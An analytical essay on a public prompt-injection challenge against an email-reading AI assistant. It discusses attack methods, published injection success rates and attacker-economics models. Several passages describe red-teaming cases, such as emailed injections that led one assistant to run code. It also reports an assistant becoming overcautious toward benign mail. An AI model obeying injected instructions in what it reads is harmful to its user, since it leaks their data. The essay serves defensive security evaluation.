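# What Failed Public Attacks Reveal About the Strongest Attackers

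## The question and a challenge nobody won

A public challenge is an open invitation to attack a system, sometimes with a prize for whoever breaks it. Lockmakers and cryptographers issued such challenges long before AI developers did. If no attack succeeds, the challenge has produced a null result, which people often take as evidence that the system is secure, especially if there were many attackers. What a null result shows, if anything, depends on who attacked, what they were able to try, and which security claim it is used to support.

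Nobody won HackMyClaw, an unusually well-documented challenge that began in February 2026. Fernando Irarrázaval built it over a weekend. He gave an AI assistant named Fiu an email address and invited anyone to write to it and try to make it reveal a file of secret keys. Fiu ran on OpenClaw, an open-source autonomous agent that runs on its owner's computer and dates from November 2025 (Krebs on Security, 2026). It used Claude Opus 4.6, then the most capable language model from the AI company Anthropic.

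Three days into the challenge, in February, Irrarázaval (2026) reported 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*. By June, the total was 6,000 attempts by about 2,000 people, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*. An attempt is one input sent to a system in order to break it. Nobody had extracted the secret by then. The average participant did rather little, sending 2.5 emails by the February count and about three by June.

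The contest tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI system reads, meant to make it act against its user. A language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's email as the same kind of text, and nothing in its design guarantees that it will obey only its owner. The contest's page, HackMyClaw (2026), compares this to SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user is the attacker and writes an input that gets the model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In HackMyClaw, Irarrázaval was the user, and the attackers were outsiders writing to his assistant.

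### The conditions of the contest

Fiu's defence was a security prompt of about fifteen lines in plain English. It forbade Fiu to reveal the file, or to disclose credentials, change its own files, run code or send data elsewhere based on anything in an email. No separate program enforced these rules. Fiu could send email, and only another instruction required it to wait for its owner's approval first. An attacker who wanted the secret in a reply therefore had to get Fiu to break both the instruction about the file and the one about approval.

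Participants learned almost nothing from a failed attempt. According to HackMyClaw, Fiu would not answer unless the attack worked; otherwise the email would only appear in a public log showing its sender and time. Irarrázaval once had Fiu send a snarky reply to the latest fifty attackers, but dropped the idea because of the cost. Also because of cost, Fiu checked its inbox every hour at first and later every three hours, so the model read emails in batches.

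The rules allowed any language, any encoding, any amount of social engineering, emails drafted with AI, and several attempts per person, within reason. Automated mass-sending, however, would get a sender rate-limited or banned. The prize was $100 at launch and reached $1,000 on 26 February, after sponsors joined. The first 4,000 emails, two thirds of the June total, had already arrived by then.

The attacks were mostly one-shot attempts. One person sent twenty variations in four minutes, and several people tried French, Spanish or Italian. The blunt attempts failed at once, according to Irarrázaval. He thought the fake support tickets and the impersonations of people in authority came closer, but he gives no measure of closeness, and it is hard to see what one would be without a leak to examine.

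The assistant's behaviour also changed during the contest. After a few hundred attacks it started to skip emails as more of the same, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email it wrote in its memory that so much traffic looked like "a coordinated security exercise" rather than ordinary malice. Emails congratulating it on reaching the top of Hacker News, the technology forum where the challenge had spread, helped it draw that inference. The 4,000 emails were therefore unequal tests, since some were greetings, some went unread or half-read, and most of the others reached an assistant that already had reason to be suspicious.

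### What people made of it

Irarrázaval concluded fairly confidently that simple instructions work and that prompt injection is a real problem but not an unsolvable one. His evidence does not fully support this, because he ran one model with one prompt and so could not separate the effect of the fifteen lines from the effect of the model. Elsewhere in the same post, he says the model is probably the reason nobody succeeded. He would have liked to test weaker models to find where resistance fails. He is more careful about the attackers, writing that the experiment stopped basic attacks and that it remains unclear what would happen with sophisticated people who have time and motivation. He worried more about a patient attacker exchanging twenty emails back and forth than about someone sending twenty variations at once.

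Willison took the result as a sign of progress. It matched his impression that the leading laboratories' work on training their models against injection has made these attacks much harder. He still would not deploy an AI system where a successful injection could do irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attacks give "no guarantees that someone with a more sophisticated approach couldn't get through".

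Most of the detailed criticism had come earlier, in the Hacker News thread *HackMyClaw*, which hentrep (2026) opened on 17 February and where Irarrázaval replied as cuchoi. Less than three hours after the thread opened, jimrandomh predicted that the defender would win, for a reason that had little to do with the model's strength. Fiu would see many attempts together, and the clumsy ones would make the subtle ones easier to spot. Irarrázaval agreed that this affected the exercise. Using a fresh assistant for each email would have fixed the problem but cost more. Another commenter, mpeg, who reported having won a similar contest with thousands of players, pointed out that batches can also help an attacker, because a well-made message can exploit the others in its batch. That is true, but it helps only the few attackers who know how to do it, whereas the clumsy emails made the model more suspicious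 of everyone's messages.

A security researcher who writes as veganmosfet raised a similar worry about memory, objecting that OpenClaw carries information from one email to the next, detects that it is under attack and becomes overcautious. The researcher recommended resetting it between emails. One participant had assumed that Fiu would read each email in isolation, but the note Fiu wrote around the 500th email shows that information did carry over, as veganmosfet said. Someone watching the public log also noticed that Fiu had begun giving labels such as "unknown" or "social engineering" to the kind of message it had earlier filed as a friendly greeting.

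A commenter called RIMR objected that anyone can configure a bot so obstinate that no stranger will trick it, and asked for proof that Fiu could still do an assistant's ordinary work. The contest provided none, because it scored leaks but not whether Fiu handled honest mail properly. Irarrázaval had suggested telling agents to treat every inbound email as an attack, and others replied that an assistant set up that way could not run a customer-service inbox, for example.

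Others complained about the silence. Attacking Fiu was like attacking a web service that never returns a response, alexhans said, whereas a persistent attacker would probe, read the answer and adjust. Irarrázaval conceded that the flood of suspicious mail was unrealistic but defended the silence, saying that most people who run OpenClaw will also forbid it to reply without approval. This seems a fair answer for a stranger who knows nothing about the target, but less so for an attacker willing to put in more work. OpenClaw is free to install, and Irarrázaval published the security prompt and a link to the agent's configuration with his February post, so a participant could have built a copy of Fiu and rehearsed on it, seeing every response. He could not have told from his inbox how many did.

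Commenters in the thread also disagreed about what had stopped the attacks. When the count stood at 400 emails, kevincloudsec argued that zero wins reflected the attack surface, meaning the set of routes by which an attacker can reach a system, more than the model. Email without replies is a narrow route. Another user replied that in that case the narrowness makes a good guardrail. That is right, and it means the whole arrangement deserves the credit. Anthropic's own tests of Opus 4.6 support this, because the results varied widely with the setting. VentureBeat reported from the model's system card, the document of test results published with a release, that prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts when the model worked in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th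 attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

### Success rates and kinds of attacker

Figures like these are attack success rates, the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, scenarios or other units. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) gives the usual definition, the proportion of attempts that get past a model's safeguards, and adds that definitions vary between studies. For the same system, the rate per attempt and the rate per scenario after 200 attempts can differ several times over, as they do in the graphical-interface figures. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that many published conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack works better, rest on comparing rates that do not measure the same thing.

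The success rate for attacks on HackMyClaw is zero out of about 6,000 attempts, zero out of about 2,000 participants, or zero out of one scenario, since everyone attacked the same assistant through the same channel for the same file. People most often repeat the 6,000 figure, which is the most flattering of the three.

A rate also depends on the kind of attacker. A casual attacker makes a few attempts with little preparation and little at stake. The averages and Irarrázaval's description suggest that the typical participant in HackMyClaw was casual, although some people who sent few emails may have thought hard about them. One person in the thread sent a single message and called it his best shot. A determined attacker has the skill, time and motive to keep working on one target. Some of the 2,000 participants may have been determined, but $100 was not going to attract many such people. One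 commenter said that many of the forum's readers would spend that much on an impulse purchase.

The other two terms describe how an attack comes about. An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted against the particular defence it faces. An automated attacker is a program, often itself an AI model, that generates attempts, tests them and improves on them. These categories overlap, since a determined attacker will normally adapt and may well write a program to do the tedious part. Anthropic uses an automated attacker to test its browser extension. The program tries and combines injection techniques already known to work, and gets 100 attempts in each environment. Against Opus 4.5, the predecessor of Fiu's model, 8.0% of its attacks succeeded on the bare model and 1.4% once Anthropic had added its improved safeguards. These rates are per attack, so even 1.4% leaves a browser that may meet hundreds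 of attacks at considerable risk.

HackMyClaw hindered both approaches. Participants received no replies, so they could adapt to the published prompt but not to how Fiu had reacted to their last email. The ban on mass-sending kept automated attackers from searching for a weakness on the live target, though they could still search on a copy.

### Three different questions

Much of the disagreement about HackMyClaw comes from people answering different questions: how often attackers like these succeed, how good the best attacker is, and whether any successful attack exists.

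The null result is fairly direct evidence of how often such attacks succeed. If thousands of emails of a certain kind all failed, the next email of that kind, sent to the same assistant under the same conditions, will very probably fail too, and a short calculation from the number of genuine tests gives an upper bound on the success rate. This is useful to someone who runs a private assistant and expects an occasional clumsy attack. But a low success rate gives limited protection to a target that many people keep attacking. As InsideOutSanta put it in hentrep's thread, spam filters are almost perfect, but people send so much spam in so many variants that a message occasionally still reaches the inbox.

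The strongest attackers are rare, so a crowd can easily include none of them. Suppose one person in 10,000 could have broken Fiu nearly every time. If 2,000 people drawn at random took part, the chance that none of them had this ability is 0.9999 to the power of 2,000, or about 82%. The contest would then most likely have ended as it did, but a company guarding something worth stealing would have been wrong to feel safe.

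There is some reason to think this is more than arithmetic. In the first days of the contest, veganmosfet said in the thread that he had already injected an OpenClaw assistant running Opus 4.6 through its Gmail connection. In June he tested his own installation with the newer Opus 4.8, and an emailed attack made the assistant run his code in 8 of 10 fresh runs (veganmosfet, 2026, *BrokenClaw Part 7*). This does not prove that Fiu would have leaked its secret file, because he was trying to control the machine and his assistant had no memory of earlier attacks to make it wary. But it does show that one skilled person with a practice copy can do far better than the average of a crowd.

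Freer access seems to matter as well. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira et al. (2026) let twenty researchers interact freely for two weeks with six AI agents that had email, lasting memory and broad access to a computer. They found ten vulnerabilities. The success rates can't be compared directly, because the agents differed from Fiu and the study counted much more than leaking one file as a vulnerability. Still, these twenty people, who could converse with their targets, achieved much more than the 2,000 who attacked Fiu without being able to converse with it.

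One successful attack proves that an attack exists, but no number of failures can prove that none does, because there are always more untried inputs than tried ones. *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, an article in The Decoder, reported that attacks on Anthropic's later model Opus 5 had succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. It also recalled that OpenAI had conceded prompt injection may never be fully solved. Both can be correct, because the Opus 5 result is a frequency in a fixed set of tests, while OpenAI's concession is about what remains possible. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had fifteen attempts still got through to Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases.

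## Deciding which attackers the claim is about

A null result like HackMyClaw's can count as evidence that a system is secure only after someone decides which attackers the system must withstand. One way is to specify those attackers in advance, based on what the asset is worth and what a capable opponent might do. The other is to infer them from the attacks defenders have observed, which often gives a very different answer.

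### Specifying the attacker in advance

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who wrote about military ciphers in 1883, argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs's principle. It is practical because a design that many people use will eventually leak, and a design is much harder to replace than a key. HackMyClaw met this standard reasonably well after Irarrázaval published Fiu's prompt, because participants then lacked only the secret itself.

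Modern cryptography also limits the attacker's effort. It calls a scheme secure if no attacker limited to a stated amount of computation can break it with more than a stated small probability. In symbols, for every algorithm A that runs for at most t steps, Pr[A succeeds] ≤ ε. Because the definition covers every such algorithm, it includes methods that nobody has thought of yet. To show that a scheme is secure in this sense, cryptographers usually prove that anyone who could break it could also solve some mathematical problem with a similar amount of computation, and then assume that the problem is too hard. The attacker in such a definition is a worst-case adversary, the strongest attacker within stated limits of access, knowledge and computation.

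This method needs an exact description of the system and a hard problem to base the proof on, and a language model that reads email provides neither. Nobody can write down the set of messages that would make Fiu leak its file, and no known proof connects leaking it to a hard problem. Even for ciphers, the guarantee covers only the kinds of access in the definition. An attacker who measures how much power a chip draws while it encrypts may recover the key without contradicting any theorem.

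Nuclear security has no proofs, so it relies on a written description of the attackers, called a design basis threat. In it, a regulator sets out the adversaries that a plant must be able to defeat, including their numbers, weapons, training and tactics, and whether they have inside help. The operator designs its guards and barriers to match, and in the United States mock attackers then test them. The state takes responsibility for anything stronger. This requires good intelligence about possible attackers and an authority that can set the limit of what operators must defeat. That limit is still a judgement, and real attackers may exceed it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made its threat more severe after the attacks of 11 September 2001 changed the view of what attackers might do, even though the plants were the same. A regulator may also be tempted to describe the threat that operators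 can afford to defeat.

The research organisation RAND applied a similar method to AI in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report on preventing the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. It defines five operational capacity levels. The lowest is roughly one person with general security skills, working for several days with up to $1,000. The highest is roughly a thousand specialists whose expertise is years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. Each level includes the capacities of those below it. Judging by the averages, the typical participant in HackMyClaw put in less effort than the lowest level allows.

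RAND then listed 38 ways to steal weights and combined expert opinion into a score from 1 to 5 for how feasible each method was for attackers at each level. Each score is for a single operation against an average technology company with ordinary security, so the chance that at least one of many operations succeeds is higher. Eight of the methods were probably infeasible for attackers at the three lower levels but feasible for those in at least one of the top two. A company that had stopped everything the lower-level attackers could do might therefore still be vulnerable to those eight methods, which it had never faced.

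The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones. This is a serious limitation, because a specification matters most where there are no observations. Putting everyone on one scale also hides differences. The third level contains hackers, terrorists and disgruntled employees, although a hacker with money poses a quite different problem from an employee who has no money but has a door pass. The scores also do not apply directly to Fiu, because the list excludes prompt injection unless it leads to running code.

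In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND researchers Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reuse the five levels to protect the know-how behind AI systems. Their framework sets out what it would take to protect a particular insight against an adversary of a particular capability, and leaves each organisation to decide which insights are worth the expense. Security claims about AI assistants would also be more useful if they specified what is protected and against whom. Instead of arguing over whether "Fiu is secure", a tester could then check a claim such as "Fiu keeps this file from a lone amateur with a few days to spend".

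### Inferring the attacker from observed attacks

A defender can instead collect records of attacks, work out who is behind them and prepare for similar ones. This requires sensors that catch most attacks, enough records to include the rarer kinds, and some reason to think future attackers will resemble past ones.

The case for excluding the worst-case attacker from a claim is that such an attacker can't target everyone. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research points out in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* (2014) that two billion internet users can't each have an attacker persistently targeting them. Even two million attackers would leave 1,000 users per attacker. Most users ignore most security advice and still escape regular harm, which is hard to explain if anything short of a perfect defence is useless. A worst-case model also doesn't help users choose between precautions, because it requires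 all of them.

Strong attackers are good at avoiding the sensors. RAND reports that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it consulted said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. An analysis of detected attacks will therefore underestimate the strongest attackers, and more records of the same kind will not correct this.

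The population of attackers also changes. An earlier RAND study found that AI assistance gave people no statistically significant advantage in offensive cyber tasks, and that they almost never completed the harder ones. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, found that by April 2026 AI had made offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. A defender who had inferred the typical attacker from 2025 records would have been out of date within months. Specified levels have the same problem if they are defined by human skill, because a lone amateur can move up a level by using AI, without becoming more skilled.

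A defender can therefore reasonably use observed attacks to set a minimum for the specification, but has to get the maximum from somewhere else.

### When an attack pays

Economics helps to explain why most attackers make little effort and a few make a great deal. An attacker who wants a profit will attack if

p × G > C,

where p is the probability of success, G the gain from a success and C the cost of the attack. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* states the condition as an average over all attacks, failures included, and counts in the cost whatever the attacker spends on finding victims and turning access into money. Herley argues that this cost is never quite zero, because if it were, attackers would hit every target continuously.

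The cost also depends on what the attacker already has. In an example from RAND, a flaw that lets an outsider run code in the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop. But a state agency that maintains a stock of such flaws pays much less for each use. The same defence can therefore make an attack unprofitable for a criminal but leave it cheap for an intelligence service. This is a reason to distrust any single figure for the cost of breaking a system.

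Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, work out what a flaw is worth to a thief who can use it repeatedly. Their thief finds an unreported flaw in software that many organisations use and robs them one after another. Let s be the chance that a theft succeeds, L the loot, c the chance of conviction and F the cost of the punishment. One theft then brings in sL − cF on average. Each theft also carries a probability d of exposing the flaw, after which the defenders repair it everywhere. The thief reaches a second theft with probability 1 − d, a third with probability (1 − d)², and so on. The sum 1 + (1 − d) + (1 − d)² + … equals 1/d, so the flaw is worth

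(sL − cF) / d.

Suppose the thief succeeds half the time, takes $10,000 when he does, and runs a 1% risk on each attempt of a punishment equivalent to $100,000. Each attempt earns him $4,000 on average. If one attempt in ten exposes the flaw, the flaw is worth $40,000 to him, and looking for it makes sense if the search costs less than that. Doubling the risk of exposure to one in five halves the value to $20,000. Halving his success rate instead lowers it to $15,000, because his average takings fall by half while the expected punishment stays the same.

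No victim in this example has more than $10,000 to lose, but the thief counts the loot from all the victims together, so a search that costs, say, $30,000 would still be worthwhile. A firm that compared that cost with only its own $10,000 would wrongly conclude that nobody would bother. The same reasoning applies to AI assistants. Many people run OpenClaw, and an injection technique that worked on Fiu might also work on their assistants, so its value to an attacker does not depend only on what one inbox contains.

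Schechter and Smith also consider a thief who automates the attack and hits many targets before anyone can issue a repair. Each additional target adds loot but also a risk of losing everything. If all targets are equally rich and each adds one percentage point of risk, the thief does best by attacking about 50 of them. Where every firm has bought the same packaged defence, a method that gets past one copy gets past the rest, so each additional target adds very little risk and the thief attacks many more. They therefore recommend custom detection tools that thieves cannot buy and practise on. This advice is compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle, because secrecy matters in an economic model by raising an attacker's costs, even though a worst-case claim should hold without it.

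The model is not based on data, and it assumes that thieves never attack at an expected loss. Schechter and Smith exclude competitors and terrorists, who benefit from the damage whether or not they steal anything. The model is more useful for judging whether a change in the defence would encourage or deter a thief than for estimating how many thieves there are.

### Attackers who need many victims

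Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, compares two attackers. Carl automates his attacks, so doubling the number of people he attacks less than doubles his costs. Klara puts work into each victim, and her costs double with her targets. Each earns N × Y × V, the number of people attacked times the share who succumb times the average value of a victim. If they spend the same amount, Klara does at least as well as Carl only when

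(Y<sub>Klara</sub> / Y<sub>Carl</sub>) × (V<sub>Klara</sub> / V<sub>Carl</sub>) ≥ N<sub>Carl</sub> / N<sub>Klara</sub>.

The right-hand side can be enormous. One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and brought in about $2,800. If it just broke even, and Klara spends an hour at the minimum wage on each victim, the same money covers 386 victims. Carl reaches about 900,000 times as many. Personal attention raises the success rate by much less. In an experiment that Herley cites, targeted phishing emails fooled 72% of people and generic ones 16%, a ratio of only 4.5. He concludes that Klara should not compete on success rate alone. She needs victims who are worth far more than average, and she needs to be able to tell who they are. Wealth is concentrated enough for this. By his figures, fewer than 2% of people in the United States have more than the average, and the rest are hardly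 worth an hour of her time, however careless they are.

Klara's handicap seems to depend a good deal on Carl's success rate. The 16% is high for a generic email. For pharmaceutical spam, Herley quotes a yield of 8 in 100 million, and at that rate 350 million emails bring in only 28 customers. Klara could match this by persuading 28 of her 386 people, or about 7%, even if each was worth no more than one of Carl's customers. Against an assistant that rejects every generic email, Carl earns nothing and Klara only has to cover her own costs, so a defence's complete success against mass attackers is little evidence of whether she can.

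Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, begin by observing that most internet users go unharmed each year despite all their weak points. In the usual weakest-link analysis, an attacker finds a user's worst mistake and exploits it. Their mass attacker must instead choose one method and use it on everybody, and his return depends on the combined effort of all the users who might resist it. They support this model with examples of insecure habits that ought to be disastrous but are very hard to exploit at a profit, such as using a dog's name as a password. Suppose the name opens one account in a thousand and each opened account yields $500. Attacking a million users would then yield $500,000. But at ten minutes per dog, finding the names takes about 167,000 hours, which costs $1.2 million even at the US minimum wage of $7.25. Most people with this insecure habit are therefore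 safe from the mass attack, although someone who already knows the dog can still get into the account.

Finding profitable victims is expensive. Suppose one target in 10,000 is profitable and an attacker needs one success in every 20 attacks to break even. The attacker must then find a visible feature that is about 500 times more common among profitable targets than among the others, according to the calculation in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*. As profitable targets get rarer, an attacker with an imperfect test has to be stricter and therefore misses most of them. In Herley's example, one target in 100,000 is viable and one attack in ten must be profitable, and less than 1% of the viable targets stand out enough to attack. This protects valuable targets that look ordinary, but not a bank's chief executive or anyone else whose value is public knowledge.

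The most extensive evidence comes from Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*. Their attacker owns a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, and is deciding whether to pay for another. Patching gradually shrinks the number of machines on which the old one works. The attacker keeps waiting as long as

C / (rN) > [δ / (λ + δ)] × Δθ.

Here C is the cost of the new exploit, r the revenue per machine, N the number of machines, λ the rate of patching and δ the rate at which the attacker discounts future income. Δθ is the additional share of machines the new exploit would open. If the new exploit targets the same version of the same software as the old one, Δθ is zero, and even a small development cost exceeds the gain. The model therefore predicts one exploit per software version, a preference for flaws that are easy to exploit, and long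 delays between new exploits. An all-powerful attacker who uses every flaw is the special case in which new exploits cost nothing.

Allodi and colleagues tested this on attack records they extracted in 2013 from the security firm Symantec, covering more than a million computers for up to three years. They looked at pairs of attacks on similar machines and checked whether the second used the same flaw as the first. It usually did, and about 20% of attacks 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit. New exploits for a version already under attack were rare. The one clear exception was a pair of flaws in Internet Explorer 7, where the code for one attack was mostly a rearrangement of the code for the other, so the second took almost no work to make. The results for server software were mixed.

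The data fit the theory, but they would also fit others. Allodi and colleagues mention that the scarcity could exist because few people have the skill to write exploits, rather than because attackers are reluctant, but they think the competitive underground market for exploits counts against this. Their regressions also account for only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines were attacked. The records contain only attacks that Symantec's products recognised, so a new method used once against one company would probably not appear. The study is therefore about mass attackers, as its authors intended, and doesn't show whether targeted attackers are equally work-averse.

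The result is a reason for caution about systems that see few attacks. If mass attackers leave a flaw alone whenever an easier one is available, then the absence of attacks on it shows that they had an easier option. They may turn to it once the easier flaw is gone.

### A month spent on one target

A defence can deter every mass attacker and still fail to protect the target that matters most. Suppose 10,000 people use the same email assistant. A successful attack would yield $200 from each of 9,999 of them. The last is the finance director of a company about to buy a competitor, and her mail is worth $400,000 to someone who trades on it.

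After a round of improvements, a generic malicious email works on one assistant in 100,000. Sending it to all 10,000 users would earn an attacker $20 on average from the ordinary users and another $4 from the small chance of hitting the finance director. If the campaign costs $100, including the work of finding and selling what it steals, the attacker loses $76 on average, so nobody runs it for profit and the users see hardly any attacks.

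Another attacker might build a copy of the assistant, study how the finance director writes and what mail she expects, and try one idea after another for a month. The month costs $20,000, including wages, equipment and the risk of punishment. If the resulting attack has a 10% chance of success, the expected gain is $40,000, twice the cost. The attack would be profitable at any probability above 5%, which is 5,000 times the success rate of the generic email.

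Thousands more failed generic emails would not change this calculation, because the decision depends on a different attacker's p. The company could change it by lowering the chance of success below 5%, by making the month's work cost more than $40,000, or by keeping the acquisition out of that mailbox so that the prize falls below $200,000. The third option is probably the easiest to verify, since it does not require knowing how good the attacker is.

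The attacker might also be able to reuse the technique. If it worked equally well on ten such directors, with no extra cost and no fix in between, the month's work would be profitable at a success rate of just over 0.5% per target. He also may not need the assistant. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human intelligence methods as highly feasible at all five levels of attacker, and bribing a secretary could also get him the finance director's mail.

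### What evidence about casual attackers is good for

Evidence about casual attackers is still useful. According to Allodi and colleagues, targeted attacks make up only a small fraction of all attacks. If most of the attackers an assistant will face are casual, then casual attackers are the right people to test it with. A small business deciding whether to let an assistant sort its mail would waste money by preparing for a thousand specialists from an intelligence agency. It has other risks to pay for, and *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* argues persuasively that defenders who try to cover every risk end up neglecting some at random.

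This argument works for the number of incidents and for a typical user's losses, but it is weaker for total losses. Suppose that in the example people with no interest in profit still send every assistant 100 generic attacks a year, and that owners lose what attackers gain. Together, the 10,000 users expect to lose about $2,400 a year. A single determined attempt on the finance director adds an expected $40,000. An insurer who priced the whole group from the record of casual attacks would charge far too little, even though the record was accurate and reflected the risk to 9,999 of the 10,000 customers.

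So the owner of an ordinary mailbox can reasonably rely on evidence about casual attackers, as long as the mailbox is not visibly valuable and a technique developed for someone else's assistant would not also work on the owner's. The second condition matters because Herley's Klara, who has to work on each victim separately, could attack many people at once, as Carl does, if she can automate what she has learned. Ordinary users would then be worth attacking again.

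### Naming the attacker

A security claim should describe its attacker in enough detail for a tester to imitate that attacker. The seven items below are usually enough. The middle column describes the typical HackMyClaw participant, and the right-hand column describes the attacker who spent a month on the finance director.

| What to state | Typical HackMyClaw participant | Month-long attacker |
|---|---|---|
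| Access: which routes into the system are open? | One email address | Email, plus staff who might be tricked or bribed |
| Knowledge of the defence | The model and, after the first days, the full security prompt | The same, plus the target's habits and contacts |
| Feedback: what does a failed attempt reveal? | Nothing beyond an entry in the public log | Every response of a private copy |
| Number of tries | About three | Unlimited on the copy, few on the target |
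| Money | No stated budget | $20,000, including wages |
| Time | Not recorded, probably little | One month |
| Motive | Curiosity and a prize of $100, later $1,000 | Information worth $400,000 |

Motive belongs on the list because it determines how long someone keeps trying and, in a public challenge, affects who takes part. Skill is not on the list because a claim can't easily limit it. A tester can verify a budget or a number of tries, but "moderately skilled" means different things to different people, and two attackers given the same month may get very different results.

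## Counting the tests and bounding the success rate

When a claim is about a particular kind of attacker, the value of a null result depends on how many times attackers of that kind have actually tested the system. An organiser's log usually overstates this number because it records everything that arrived. For example, HackMyClaw's 6,000 emails amounted to fewer than 6,000 tests.

### From a log to a number of tests

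The dataset from *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a much bigger email challenge, shows how much filtering can shrink a log. Participants made 461,640 submissions but sent only 208,095 distinct texts, because many people tried the same text against several levels of the challenge. Participants could also send messages that were not attacks, to see how the defences reacted, so the organisers picked out the texts that had made the assistant call its email-sending tool, even if the attack failed later. That left 25,323 texts, about one in 18 of the submissions.

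This filter does not suit a null result, because it throws out every genuine attack that failed completely. For HackMyClaw, someone would have to read the emails, judge which ones were attacks, and remove exact copies. Removing copies takes some care, because a language model may respond differently to the same text the second time. Emails that the model never processed don't count either. Fiu skipped some. Irarrázaval recounts in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* that the traffic led Google to suspend the email account for three days, so others may have been lost.

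If the system changes during the test, attempts before and after the change test two different systems. Fiu changed around the 500th email, when it noted that it seemed to be in a security exercise. Only the first 500 or so emails are direct evidence about an assistant that has no reason to expect an attack, and Fiu may have gradually become more cautious even during those.

### Attempts that resemble one another

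An assistant that detects one fake support ticket will probably detect the next one from the same sender, so the second ticket adds some information, but less than a new idea would. The intraclass correlation, r, measures how similar the results are within a group, such as one sender's tickets. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the share of the total variance that lies between groups. It is 0 if one result in a group doesn't help predict the others, and 1 if all the results in a group agree.

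Suppose each result has variance σ². The sum of m independent results then has variance mσ². If the results are correlated, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds rσ², so the variance of the sum becomes mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ². This is larger by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r, called the design effect. Dividing the number of attempts n by the design effect gives the effective number of attempts:

n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

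The effective number of attempts is how many independent attempts would measure the success rate equally precisely. With 6,000 attempts, three per sender and a within-sender correlation of r = 0.5, the design effect is 2 and the effective number is 3,000. At the same correlation, the person who sent Fiu twenty variations in four minutes contributed about two effective attempts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes this kind of correction as a sliding scale between counting every attempt and counting each group only once.

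The correction can be large even when the correlation looks modest. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, used 2,400 answers, 20 to each prompt. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the design effect was 5.90 and the 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent ones.

Grouping by sender still doesn't account for different people having the same idea. Suppose HackMyClaw's emails used 40 strategies, with 150 emails for each, and r was again 0.5. The effective number would be about 79. With this correlation, 40 groups can never be worth more than 80 independent attempts, however large they become. Another 6,000 emails using the same strategies would therefore add almost nothing, and less than one new strategy would.

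A null result gives no estimate of r, because every attempt had the same outcome and there is no variance to estimate it from. The organiser has to take r from a similar challenge that had some successes, or send the same emails to a weaker model and see which succeed together. The value of 0.5 used here is an assumption. The formula also uses the average group size, which is a reasonable approximation when groups are somewhat unequal but a poor one if a few people send most of the emails.

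Even the effective number can be misleading when an attacker adapts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that an expert who sends a hundred messages, choosing each based on the last, has run one trial, not a hundred. A second trial would need a different person and nothing carried over from the first. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse such statistics in their own favour by counting each message as a separate trial.

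### An upper bound from zero successes

Suppose each of n independent tests succeeds with probability p. They all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a clean record would be very surprising, so the record rules out large values of p. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper bound

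p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, so the bound is approximately 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who had operated on a series of patients without a complication and were tempted to report a risk of zero. They advise using it when the series has more than 30 patients.

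The table applies the exact formula to HackMyClaw. The number of serious participants is invented, because nobody recorded how hard people tried.

| What counts as one test | Number of tests | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| An email, if all were independent | 6,000 | 0.05% |
| An email, with three per sender and r = 0.5 | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| A person | 2,000 | 0.15% |
| An email sent before Fiu suspected an exercise | 500 | 0.6% |
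| A serious participant | 50 | 5.8% |
| The assistant as a whole | 1 | 95% |

The same contest therefore supports a bound of 0.05% or one more than a hundred times higher, depending on the unit. The unit should match the claim. Emails are the right unit for predicting whether the next casual email will succeed, and people are the right unit for predicting whether the next person will get in, given about three tries. For a claim about determined attackers, only the determined participants count, and if there were 50 of them, a success rate of one in 20 would be compatible with the result. The last row applies to the question of how many other assistants, set up by other owners, would survive the same treatment. HackMyClaw tested only one assistant, so it provides almost no evidence on that question.

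Kaur warns that using an effective number in this formula is only a rough approach, because the formula assumes whole, independent trials. A beta-binomial model, which lets success rates vary from sender to sender, is more principled. With 2,000 senders, three emails each and r = 0.5, it gives a bound of about 0.08% instead of 0.10%. This difference matters much less than whether we count emails or people.

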